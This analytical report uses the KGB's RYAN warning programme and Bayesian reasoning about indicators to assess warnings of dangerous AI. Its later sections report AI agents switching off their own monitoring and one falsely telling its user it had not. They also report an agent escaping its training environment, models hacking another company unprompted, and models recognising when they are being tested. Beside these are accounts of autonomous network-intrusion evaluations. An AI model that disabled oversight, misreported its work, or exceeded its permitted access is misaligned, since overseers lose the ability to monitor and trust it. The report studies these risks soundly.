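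Suppose the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. An analyst watches for officials working late, soldiers losing their leave and a rise in coded radio traffic. Each appears in 90 per cent of attack weeks and 10 per cent of ordinary weeks, so each has a likelihood ratio of 9. One week he sees all three. If they are independent, he can multiply the ratios.

Odds of attack = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 ÷ 9,999

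Probability of attack = 729 ÷ (729 + 9,999) ≈ 6.8 per cent

So the alarm is probably false even though all three indicators are fairly good. In 10,000 weeks, or about 192 years, all three would appear together by chance in about ten peaceful weeks, and there would be one attack.

However, the signs are unlikely to be independent. A single military exercise can keep officials at their desks, cause leave to be cancelled and increase coded radio traffic. If one exercise caused all three, an analyst who has seen one sign learns nothing new from the other two.

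Probability of attack = 9 ÷ (9 + 9,999) ≈ 0.09 per cent

By counting one cause three times, he has made an attack seem about 75 times as likely as it is.

Grabo cites university experiments in which people who used Bayes' theorem reached higher probabilities than people who judged by instinct. She saw this as an advantage of the theorem because she thought analysts were generally too cautious. She may be right when the evidence comes from separate sources. But when the signs share a cause, instinctive judgements may be more accurate, because the theorem gives a sound answer only if the user has worked out how the signs are related.

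The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody could have measured in 1983 because no country had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival. If the analyst had thought the weekly chance of war was 1 in 1,000, the same three signs would have raised it to 42 per cent when he treated them as independent, but only to 0.9 per cent when he traced them to one exercise. A frightened analyst who ignored shared causes could therefore have put the chance of war near even, while a calm one who read the same cables but allowed for shared causes could have put it near zero.

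The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987) describes Proud Scout, an American command exercise held from 12 to 21 November 1987. The National Security Council staff took part, and the State Department and other agencies set up crisis groups. Officials tested plans to mobilise the armed forces and the economy, and rehearsed evacuating civilians and supplying them with food and medicine. According to the KGB, these measures simultaneously touched on "basically all aspects" of the possible indicators of a sudden attack.

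That year's Able Archer had ended two days before Proud Scout began. The KGB reported that 45 Pershing II launchers had been made ready in addition to the 27 missiles already on alert, and that American bombers had flown near the Kola Peninsula. Yet its analysts did not predict an attack. They expected NATO to be less active in December because the year's exercises were over. Their only stated worry was that American planes and satellites had begun to watch Iran continuously.

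So by 1987 the KGB could recognise that many indicators came from a single exercise. This does not show that it would have done so in 1983. US-Soviet relations were much better in 1987, and within weeks Reagan and Gorbachev would sign a treaty to scrap the Pershings. The analysts may have been calm because they had learned to allow for exercises, or because they no longer thought an attack likely.

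An attacker might use an exercise as cover, as KGB headquarters had warned its stations. But a real exercise and a disguised attack would both produce late nights, cancelled leave and coded messages, so those signs have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should leave the estimated probability of attack unchanged. An analyst would have to look for something that an attack needs and an exercise does not.

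### Signs that count whatever happens

An indicator is useful only if some possible observation would lower the estimated risk of attack. If seeing heavier traffic at a border would make an analyst more worried, seeing no increase should make him at least slightly less worried.

Several of the indicators the Stasi added in 1986 seem to break this rule. Its officers were to report either a fall or a rise in transit travel between West Germany and West Berlin. They were also to report if American, British and French soldiers stopped visiting East Berlin or came much more often, and if West German border forces withdrew or brought in reinforcements.

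These entries are easier to defend than they look, because an unusual change in either direction can be a warning. Suppose that traffic rises in 30 per cent of attack weeks, falls in 30 per cent and stays steady in 40 per cent. In ordinary weeks it rises in 10 per cent, falls in 10 per cent and stays steady in 80 per cent. A rise or a fall has a likelihood ratio of 3, while steady traffic has a ratio of 0.5. The indicator works as long as the analyst also halves the odds of an attack in every week of steady traffic.

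Together, the entries on Western intelligence services covered every level of activity. One was more intelligence activity of all kinds against the Warsaw Pact, and another was that Western officers abroad might reduce their work or stop it. A third was that the services might try "to maintain the usual activity routine" when other events should have made them busier. This last entry applied only when the Stasi expected an increase, and an enemy hiding his plans might well behave that way. But a service with no plans to hide would also keep to its routine most of the time. If it did so in 95 per cent of the weeks when the Stasi expected an increase, and an attacker did so in all of them, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.05.

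The KGB catalogue of 1984 has a similar pair of entries, listing both extensive exercises by American strategic forces and an end to scheduled exercises at missile training sites as signs of attack. Each is plausible on its own, since an attacker might use exercises as cover or might need the training crews for the attack itself. But the catalogue lists nothing that should reassure an analyst, such as generals on holiday or missiles undergoing routine repair, so an analyst who worked only from the list had no means of reducing his suspicions.

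Grabo recommended that analysts also compile "negative indications", preparations that an attacker would have to make but has not made. They had to keep these separate from preparations they could not observe. The Stasi could not reliably monitor American strategic nuclear forces, so it could infer very little from a lack of reports about them. American analysts overlooked the distinction in 1984, when they apparently treated Soviet units they knew nothing about as quiet.

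### What officers had reason to report

The KGB's leaders demanded RYAN reports. Andropov told KGB officers in a secret speech in March 1981, published by the National Security Archive, that he believed the international situation had never worsened so acutely since the Second World War. According to Fischer, headquarters told stations in January 1982 to give RYAN a high priority in their annual plans. In March it sent the senior officer who coordinated the requirements to Washington to oversee the work there. An officer who reported month after month that he had seen nothing would have seemed either lazy or badly informed.

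Gordievsky's claim that stations had to pass on alarming news they doubted is consistent with this pressure, and Wolf wrote that the orders on the East German side were not open to discussion. Doubt is easily lost in such a system, because the officer who collects a rumour knows how weak it is, but a reader in Moscow may see only that the London station has reported something. If stations in three capitals pick up the same newspaper story, he may also take it for three separate confirmations and wrongly multiply their weight as evidence.

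Many accounts describe a vicious circle between frightened leaders and alarming reports, but the evidence is stronger for some of its links than for others. Leaders certainly demanded reports. Officers probably sent in material they doubted, though the evidence for this comes mostly from Gordievsky. The evidence that such material reached the leaders comes from Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, whom Fischer cites. Shvets wrote that information from RYAN cables went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. He is a useful witness because he served at a different station from Gordievsky, but his claim does not establish what the briefings contained or whether they frightened anybody.

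The evidence is weakest for the last step, in which alarming reports lead to greater demand. The clearest increase in demand came with the cable of February 1983, which attributed RYAN's new urgency to the Pershing II missiles due in West Germany. There is no sign that earlier reports from the stations prompted it. If reports and demand had been reinforcing each other, the KGB's interest should also have lasted, but it began to fade around the middle of 1984.

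A feedback loop can increase the number of reports without running out of control. Suppose 100 alarming reports lead headquarters to press its officers harder, which produces 50 more reports, then another 25, with each round half the size of the last. The total approaches 200. If each round instead produced more reports than the last, the total would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it. The evidence on RYAN fits the first pattern better. The KGB kept pressing its officers for some months after Andropov died in February 1984, which suggests that his death did not stop a runaway loop. Pressure from above probably inflated the reporting, but there is little evidence that the reporting then drove the leaders towards panic.

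The KGB had partly guarded against inflated reports by keeping its catalogue from officers abroad, since an officer who knows exactly which signs headquarters wants can easily report them. But an officer who did not know why blood stocks or parked cars mattered was less able to judge which of his observations were worth reporting.

### When a warning justifies action

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. A government can decide how sure it needs to be before acting by comparing the harm of acting on a false alarm, C, with the loss that acting would avert if the attack were real, L. Let p be the probability that the attack is real.

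Expected cost of acting when there is no attack = (1 − p) × C

Expected loss from failing to act when there is one = p × L

Acting is the better choice when the second is larger than the first, so when pL > (1 − p)C. Rearranging this gives the rule:

Act if p > C ÷ (C + L)

Steps with a small C need very little evidence. Grabo came close to this point when she wrote that a policymaker should consider the consequences of an attack as well as its odds, and that even a remote danger may call for action. But she was writing about whether to take a warning seriously, which mostly concerns L. What to do next depends on C, which is far larger for a missile launch than for a night shift.

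For a nuclear first strike, both costs come from the same two wars. Call the damage of being attacked without striking first 100,000 units, and suppose that striking first would cut it to 80,000. Then L is 20,000, the damage averted. C is 80,000, because a government that strikes on a false alarm starts a war that would not otherwise have happened. Here are three steps that Soviet leaders might have considered, with the other costs in the same invented units:

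| Step | Cost if the alarm is false (C) | Loss averted if it is true (L) | Act if the probability exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff command posts round the clock | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Arm aircraft where the other side can see them | 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% |
| Launch a nuclear first strike | 80,000 | 20,000 | 80% |

An analyst who traced his three signs to one exercise and arrived at 0.09 per cent could still recommend extra staff in the command posts, a small step that ends when the staff go home on Friday. He could not recommend arming aircraft, because the other side might take alarm and arm its own, which is why C is so much higher for that step. If he had wrongly treated the signs as independent and arrived at 6.8 per cent, he would have recommended arming the aircraft too.

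The same mistake could justify a nuclear strike. If two more signs appeared, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, and all five were treated as independent, the probability would rise to about 86 per cent, which is above the threshold for a strike. If all five came from one exercise, the correct figure would still be 0.09 per cent. One exercise could easily match five entries in a catalogue of hundreds.

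The threshold of 80 per cent is the share of the damage that would remain after striking first. A weapon that prevented nine-tenths of the damage would lower the threshold to 10 per cent. The better a first strike works, the less certain a frightened government needs to be that an attack is coming, which is one reason accurate missiles and exposed command posts make a crisis more dangerous. In 1983 neither side could have prevented most of the damage, because each had missile submarines that would survive. The threshold also rises if a government counts the people it would kill on the other side.

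The rule leaves out the value of waiting. If the analyst will know much more in an hour, he should usually delay any step that he can take just as well then. The case for waiting is strongest for launching a strike, which can't be taken back, unless the leaders believe they will be dead within the hour. The fear of decapitation was so dangerous because it gave leaders that reason not to wait.

The rule also helps to explain why officers might report things they did not believe. Sending a doubtful cable took a KGB officer an hour's work, while withholding a true one might have ended his career. If losing his career were 500 times as bad as losing the hour, he should report anything with more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being real. That would be sensible as long as his readers understood how low his threshold for reporting was.

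### What checklists are good for

Grabo wrote that "the mere ticking off of items" on a list has never produced a warning and never will. She thought an analyst would hardly need to look at the list in normal times. She still defended making one, mainly because people learned from writing it. To write a good list, they had to work out in detail what an enemy would do before an attack, and specialists who knew how an army moved its fuel had to talk to people who knew how wars began. A list can also help collectors know what to look for and help tired analysts remember signs they might otherwise forget.

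Her main argument was that missed warnings were the more common failure. She wrote that American analysts had plenty of signs before the wars and invasions in Korea in 1950, Suez and Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Middle East in 1973, but too many people would not believe them. High standards of proof could also delay the recognition of a threat. Two North Vietnamese regiments reached South Vietnam in the winter of 1964-65, and the American analysts who tracked enemy units took ten months to accept that the regiments were there. An analyst who works from a checklist at least has to record unwelcome evidence.

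This is a good argument, but Grabo's examples were all cases in which an attack came. Governments hold inquiries after surprise attacks but seldom investigate a week in which the signs appeared and no attack followed, so the recorded history of warning contains far more missed attacks than false alarms. Grabo answered the charge that warning analysts cry wolf by saying that the good ones often calmed people down when rumours spread, because they knew the facts. That may well be true of good analysts, but it is harder to believe of an officer in London whose orders were to find signs of war.

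A false alarm and an early warning can also be the same message. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August 1968 had moved to the border on 7 and 8 May and waited for more than three months. An analyst who warned each week that they would invade within seven days would have been wrong about fourteen times before he was right, but he would have deserved more credit than a colleague who correctly called the deployment an exercise every week until the invasion. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects more generally to sorting warnings into successes and failures. In the Czechoslovak case, a better test would have been whether the warning led anyone to prepare sensibly while the troops waited.

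Grabo estimates that things are "pretty normal" about 95 per cent of the time, so an analyst with no information could report every day that the situation was normal and usually be right. This is a reason not to judge a checklist simply by counting its false alarms, since an analyst who never warned would score best.

### How analysts try to reduce false alarms

One remedy is to focus on a few key indicators and ignore most of the rest. The KGB's Lev Shapkin wanted measures that were indispensable to an attack, while the Stasi wanted signs that pointed to one unambiguously. If an indispensable measure is absent, the attack cannot happen yet. An unambiguous sign is useful when it appears, because little else could explain it. Headquarters staff working at night are almost indispensable to an attack, but they could easily be there for other reasons. The closing of the great museums might point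 clearly to an attack without being necessary for one.

The best key indicators have both qualities. Grabo told analysts to ask of any sign, "how rare is it?" She objected to the common remark that all indicators are ambiguous, arguing that full national mobilisation and the release of nuclear weapons to commanders do not happen in exercises. *Combating Surprise*, an article in the CIA's own journal, describes a newer version of the same idea, in which analysts map the steps that would have to come before the event they fear.

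Suppose an analyst wants to distinguish an ordinary NATO exercise from an attack disguised as one. With invented figures, he might write:

| Sign | In an ordinary exercise | In a disguised attack | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters work round the clock | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Staff send requests to use nuclear weapons | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Real warheads leave storage | 1% | 80% | 80 |
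| Soldiers' families leave West Germany | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Officers go on leave as planned | 60% | 15% | 0.25 |

The request to use nuclear weapons is the most frightening item on the list when considered on its own, but in an exercise like Able Archer it is not evidence of an attack. Warheads leaving storage would be a strong sign of attack. If the analyst were confident that the warheads had stayed in storage, he could divide the odds of attack by about five. He would learn much less from families staying at home, because most attackers in his table would have left them there to preserve surprise.

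The figures for ordinary weeks have to come from a baseline, which records how often each sign appears when nothing is wrong. The Stasi had recognised the need for one by 1986. An observer can't tell whether there are "more cars than usual" at a ministry without having counted them on an ordinary day. To be useful during an exercise, a baseline also has to include earlier exercises. Grabo advised analysts to keep a chronology that lists events by the date they happened, rather than the date they were reported, and includes their own side's actions. An analyst with such a record can see that a dozen signs began on the morning an exercise started, or that an enemy alert followed an alert by his own government.

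A likelihood ratio compares how often a sign appears before an attack with how often it appears otherwise, and a baseline supplies only the second figure. Grabo thought the best guide was what a country had done in a real crisis, and American analysts refined their lists of Soviet indicators after watching the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The KGB had no Western nuclear attack to learn from, so for RYAN it had to guess how often each sign would appear before one.

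Another remedy is to consider rival explanations. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles he wrote for CIA analysts from 1978 to 1986, Richards Heuer (1999) described a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list every explanation they can think of, ideally with colleagues who see things differently. They then draw a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and rate each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with every explanation (Dhami et al., 2019). This helps them see which evidence distinguishes between the explanations. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes.

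RYAN's catalogue had its watchers check events against only one explanation, preparations for an attack, and a great many events fit that. A grid comparing it with a second explanation, "routine exercise", would have shown that most of those events fitted both equally well. But a grid does not correct every error. An analyst who enters three effects of one exercise in three rows may still count them three times, and the grid does not account for how rare nuclear attacks are.

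Grabo's questions about motive help with the problem that attacks are rare. She suggested asking whether a country's leaders were committed to their aim, whether force could achieve it, whether they had the means, whether they had run out of political options and whether the risk was tolerable. A Soviet analyst who asked this about NATO in November 1983 would have struggled to answer yes to the last two. The KGB's computer model suggested that the United States was winning the contest without a war, and American cities were still exposed to Soviet submarines. Grabo thought two negative answers made an attack much less likely. She admitted that the test would have failed in 1962, when the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba despite an extreme risk, so an analyst can use it to lower the estimated likelihood of an attack but not to rule one out.

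The political scientist Richard Betts doubted that better methods could do much about the worst intelligence failures. He thought these came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and that many sources of error are dilemmas nobody can resolve. He considered popular remedies such as worst-case analysis and devil's advocates either impractical or likely to create new problems while solving old ones. RYAN illustrates the trouble with worst-case analysis. It made a repeat of 1941 less likely by treating ordinary Western behaviour as possible preparation for war, and every remedy for its false alarms would have reduced that protection. A shorter list would miss an attack that began in an unexpected way, and an analyst who explained away signs during exercises would also explain them away when an exercise was cover for an attack.

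## What does the case suggest for judging warnings about dangerous AI?

Like the KGB, companies that build advanced AI have to act on signs of something that has never happened. They and their governments worry that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, attack critical computer systems by itself or escape its developers' control. Most of their evidence comes from tests and minor incidents.

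Writers on AI have drawn on the Cold War mainly to discuss rivalry between states. The best-known example is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose an AI strategy modeled on nuclear deterrence. The comparisons below between RYAN and AI incidents, tests and yardsticks are original to this report, so they are supported only by the reasoning given here.

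### Thresholds, incidents and outside testers

A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or halt. RYAN had no known equivalent, since nobody has found a rule for how many indicators would have justified warning the Soviet leadership.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and uses "early warning evaluations" meant to give warning before a model reaches one.

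Developers often act before they are sure. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. While GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out the Critical level and stepped up its testing of safeguards. These precautions are a good way to use weak evidence because they are easy to take and do little harm if the alarm is false. A nervous Soviet general could sensibly have put extra staff in his command posts for the same reason.

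A halt is much more burdensome, and developers have been less willing to commit to one. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped an earlier promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would determine the pace of development.

Capability thresholds concern what an AI model can do, while incident reports describe what models have done. The KGB's computer model of relative power and its watch list differed in a similar way. People who confuse capability with intent will misjudge AI too, because being able to break into a bank doesn't show that an AI model is inclined to do it.

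KGB officers working on RYAN had reason to pass on alarms they doubted. AI companies have nearly the opposite incentive. A company that finds its own model dangerous may have to delay a product, so it has reason to explain the finding away. This is the main argument for outside evaluators such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the nonprofit METR and the security company Irregular. But evaluators have an incentive to report danger, because one that found nothing alarming for three years would struggle to get press coverage.

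### The agents that weakened their monitoring

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI updated a public report on two incidents with its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair. Somebody had earlier told it not to send messages during a search, and it took this to cover the alerts too. Another agent, which was migrating a program, removed the program's monitoring so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told its user that it had not done so. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and read routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

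OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents had kept pursuing their tasks past a limit they should have respected. It also said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

The incidents favour a mundane explanation, though an agent that wanted to escape oversight would also turn off its monitoring and then deny it. Such an agent would probably also do this when its task gave it no excuse, and use its freedom for something afterwards. Each of these agents had an ordinary reason connected with its work, and ABC News reports no further misconduct by either. The false denial is harder to explain this way, though models sometimes describe their finished work inaccurately for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

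Two incidents within days of each other may not be independent, even if they seem to confirm each other. If both agents ran on similar models, a single flaw in training could explain both incidents, just as one NATO exercise could set off several of RYAN's indicators. An analyst should therefore not treat them as two separate discoveries. Because the NATO exercise was harmless, an analyst who identified it as the shared cause could relax. But a shared flaw in training may itself be a reason to worry, since every copy of the model would have it.

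The incidents are also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents completed. If they did millions, some would have removed a safeguard by accident, much as analysts who check a long enough list of indicators always find something. But OpenAI could count only the incidents it noticed, and switching off a monitor makes an incident harder to notice. A company that was reassured by a lack of reports about an agent whose monitor was off would be repeating the mistake American analysts apparently made about Soviet units in 1984.

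Motive matters less here than it did in 1983. Soviet commanders needed to know whether NATO meant to attack, because an exercise did them no harm. An agent that turns off an alarm weakens monitoring even if it acted through a misunderstanding. Making monitors harder for agents to disable is therefore worthwhile whichever explanation is true, and OpenAI says it is working on this. It is also developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The company would want better evidence that the sinister explanation was true, or that the failures were common, to justify withdrawing every agent from service.

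### A test on a simulated network

A more dramatic warning came on 1 December 2026, when the UK's AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI asked three OpenAI models to break into it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

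Eight months earlier, the institute had tested models on an easier network called The Last Ones, which required a 32-step attack. It reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed an average of 16 steps.

The success on Zero Energy is real, but what it means depends heavily on the conditions under which it occurred. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes most of them clearly.

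| Condition | Consequence for what a success shows |
| --- | --- |
| The institute left no deliberate way in | Stronger evidence of skill than success on The Last Ones, which had a planted route |
| The models had their cyber safeguards switched off | Evidence of what the model can do, but not of what a member of the public could get it to do |
| No security team was watching | No evidence on whether the model could avoid detection |
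| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Weak evidence that they could break in from outside |
| The network was small, without cloud systems or real users | Unclear, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search |
| The models had no internet access | If anything, the test was harder than a real attack |

Luck is a poor explanation of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row, because a model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would manage that about once in 20 series (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But every run began with the same setup error, so the 12 successes are not independent evidence that the model can get in from outside, and another hundred runs on the same network would not have helped. The institute plans to separate the two problems in its next version by using one starting point outside the network and one inside.

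GPT-5.6 Sol's failures allow a comparison under nearly the same conditions, which RYAN never had. If the setup error had made the network easy to break into, Sol, the older model, should have got in too. Its failures suggest that the Astra models are much better, although the institute thought Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

It is hard to tell from a pass or a fail how much better a model is. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and one failure ends it. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 95 to 99 per cent would raise its chance of completing the attack from about 19 per cent (0.95³²) to about 72 per cent (0.99³²). Real agents can retry a failed step, so the effect is usually weaker, but a modest gain in reliability can still look like a sudden leap.

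Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more gradual picture, based on separate tests of attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, so the results don't support the idea that Astra can break into anything. Because a different organisation ran different tests, their agreement about a sharp rise is stronger evidence than extra runs on Zero Energy would be.

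AISI's test can also err by understating what a model can do. The institute wanted readers to treat its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a pass shows only what a model did in that environment. It had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but both Astra models solved it at the first opportunity. It had also repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during the year. Forecasters whose estimates keep proving too low should suspect that their current ones are too low as well.

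The test justified a practical response. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations to reassess their resilience. (Five hours was the fastest run, not a typical one.) If a company checks its defences and finds them adequate, it has wasted a few weeks of work. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The institute thought its results supported the company's Critical rating. That seems fair, because finding a new way through a hardened network is close to OpenAI's own definition, though the extra access at the start makes the match imperfect.

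### A limit on perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a common measure of general ability rather than one skill, with limits that every developer would agree not to cross without adequate safeguards.

The measure is perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, so developers should track how well their models do it. Perplexity is calculated from the probability that the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next:

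Perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities)

If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is the cube root of 1/64, or 1/4. The model's perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

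Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and thought the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not propose a value for that limit or specify who would check that developers complied and what would happen to those that didn't.

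The closest Soviet parallel to a perplexity limit is the KGB's score for the balance of power, which was also a single number with a critical level and, apparently, no agreed response. But a Soviet score of 40 might have encouraged leaders to think about war, while a model that reached a perplexity limit would only be delayed until its developer improved the safeguards. This kind of limit works more like a checkpoint than an alarm, so it can tolerate more mistakes.

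Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. It is also easy to game, and a limit based on it would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

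Good evidence supports his point about what the measure misses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, so a limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied open models, which anyone can download and run. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the most advanced open models (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the strongest private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

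The people RYAN watched could not easily game it, because the KGB kept its catalogue of indicators secret. But every developer would know exactly how a perplexity limit worked, and one that wanted to stay on the permitted side could, for example, leave the relevant kind of text out of early training and teach it later. OpenAI also measured perplexity on its own computer code, so a shared limit would need a shared body of text that no developer could prepare for.

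OpenAI's figures also show how differently people can read one indicator. Cotra and Denain's METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This would alarm a reader who fears that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

A more ordinary cause could have produced the same curve. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. It then released a model that combined two years of research and could use the computing power accumulated in the meantime. On this view, the steep part of the curve shows a company catching up. The commenter did not claim to be certain, but treated this as the default explanation unless someone offered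 a better one. RYAN's analysts would have done well to consider ordinary explanations for parked cars in the same way. Catching up should be temporary, so the next few models will help to decide between the two explanations.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of the same models' capability did not break their trends when the loss did. METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that the discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use longer answers. Whatever the reason, whether a limit produced a warning would have depended on which of these measures it was tied to.

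Perplexity seems more useful as one measure among several than as a trigger on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate for one such metric. A sudden fall in loss is a good reason for a developer to test a model more thoroughly and share the results. But it is a weak reason to conclude that the model is dangerous, just as a nearly unchanged loss is a weak reason to conclude that it is safe.

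### A pause as a reversible step

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent got out of its closed training environment. Altman and Brockman wrote that stopping came "at a real competitive cost".

The company had also paused before. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Alex Heath as reporting that it had stopped training Astra for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run while it added new safeguards. Altman told Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably do what their developers intended.

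A pause has some advantages that no military precaution had in 1983. OpenAI could resume training with its models intact, and it could use the time to find out more. The pause also gave rival companies no reason to feel endangered, whereas an American alert during Able Archer might have led Soviet commanders to arm more aircraft.

A rival may well use the time to get ahead, though, and OpenAI can't regain a lost lead by restarting its computers. This matters more the longer a pause lasts, which is why Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules. If a developer paused every week, its staff would soon treat the pauses as a nuisance. Still, a short pause is worth these risks when the company is investigating an actual escape. The escape had already happened, so the company did not have to infer it from a pattern of weak signs.

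### How AI tests differ from watching an enemy

AI researchers can repeat a test almost exactly with one thing changed, which the KGB could not do with Able Archer. They can give a model the same task thousands of times, reword the instructions and see whether it still removes the monitor.

Even so, showing that a failure is rare takes many runs. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent disables its monitoring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, researchers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If the company's agents completed a million tasks a day, a failure rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 100 failures a day.

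Those 30,000 clean runs would show very little if the model behaved differently whenever it recognised a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell test transcripts from ordinary use much better than chance, though less well than people could. The danger in 1983 was that observers would mistake an exercise for preparation for a real attack, whereas in AI testing the observers run the exercise and the model may recognise it as one.

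When a model can recognise a test, evaluators could make the same mistake as the Stasi, which listed an enemy's ordinary routine as a possible sign of attack. A suspicious evaluator may treat bad behaviour as a sign of danger and good behaviour as a sign that the model is hiding something. A clean result from a model that has recognised the test is weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger. Better tests, such as ones built from real work, can make a clean result more informative.

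There is no base rate for an AI catastrophe, just as there was none for a surprise nuclear attack. But smaller AI failures have occurred. In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to, and OpenAI called this the first known autonomous AI cyberattack. Researchers can study how often such incidents happen and what precedes them, but they can't know whether a catastrophe would develop in the same way on a larger scale.

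The harm from acting on a false alarm differs too. A Soviet leader who launched a first strike on a false alarm would have caused the war he feared. A company that delays a harmless model loses money, and the public waits longer for the model's benefits. Those losses can be large, particularly if the model would have helped to cure a disease, but most are far smaller than the harm of releasing a model that people can't control. The rule that a step needs little evidence if it would do little harm when mistaken therefore supports acting on AI warnings much earlier than it would have supported a Soviet strike.

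### Early triggers and the fear of alarmism

People who accept all this still disagree about how soon to act. In an earlier episode, OpenAI took an unreleased model out of internal use for further testing after it caused problems. Dean W. Ball, who works at the company, wrote that the answer was careful measurement and monitoring, with "neither alarmism nor complacency". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had acted but troubled that this counted as good news. He wrote that a developer is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching the latest problem.

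Their disagreement depends on whether dangerous models will fail in small ways first. If they will, developers can learn from each failure, and halting after every one would waste a lot of time. But if patching removes only the failures people can see, the ones nobody catches will remain, and the record will look best just before something goes badly wrong. The agents that weakened their own monitoring are some evidence for Mowshowitz's worry, because weaker monitoring can hide other failures, although OpenAI did find these agents.

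Others object to drastic measures altogether. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread gradually enough for institutions to adapt. They prefer measures that make society more resilient, such as better cyber defences, to restrictions that would concentrate AI in a few hands. AI has since progressed faster than many sceptics expected, which weakens the claim that institutions will have time to adapt. Their preference for resilience holds up better, and Britain's advice after the Zero Energy test was a measure of that type.

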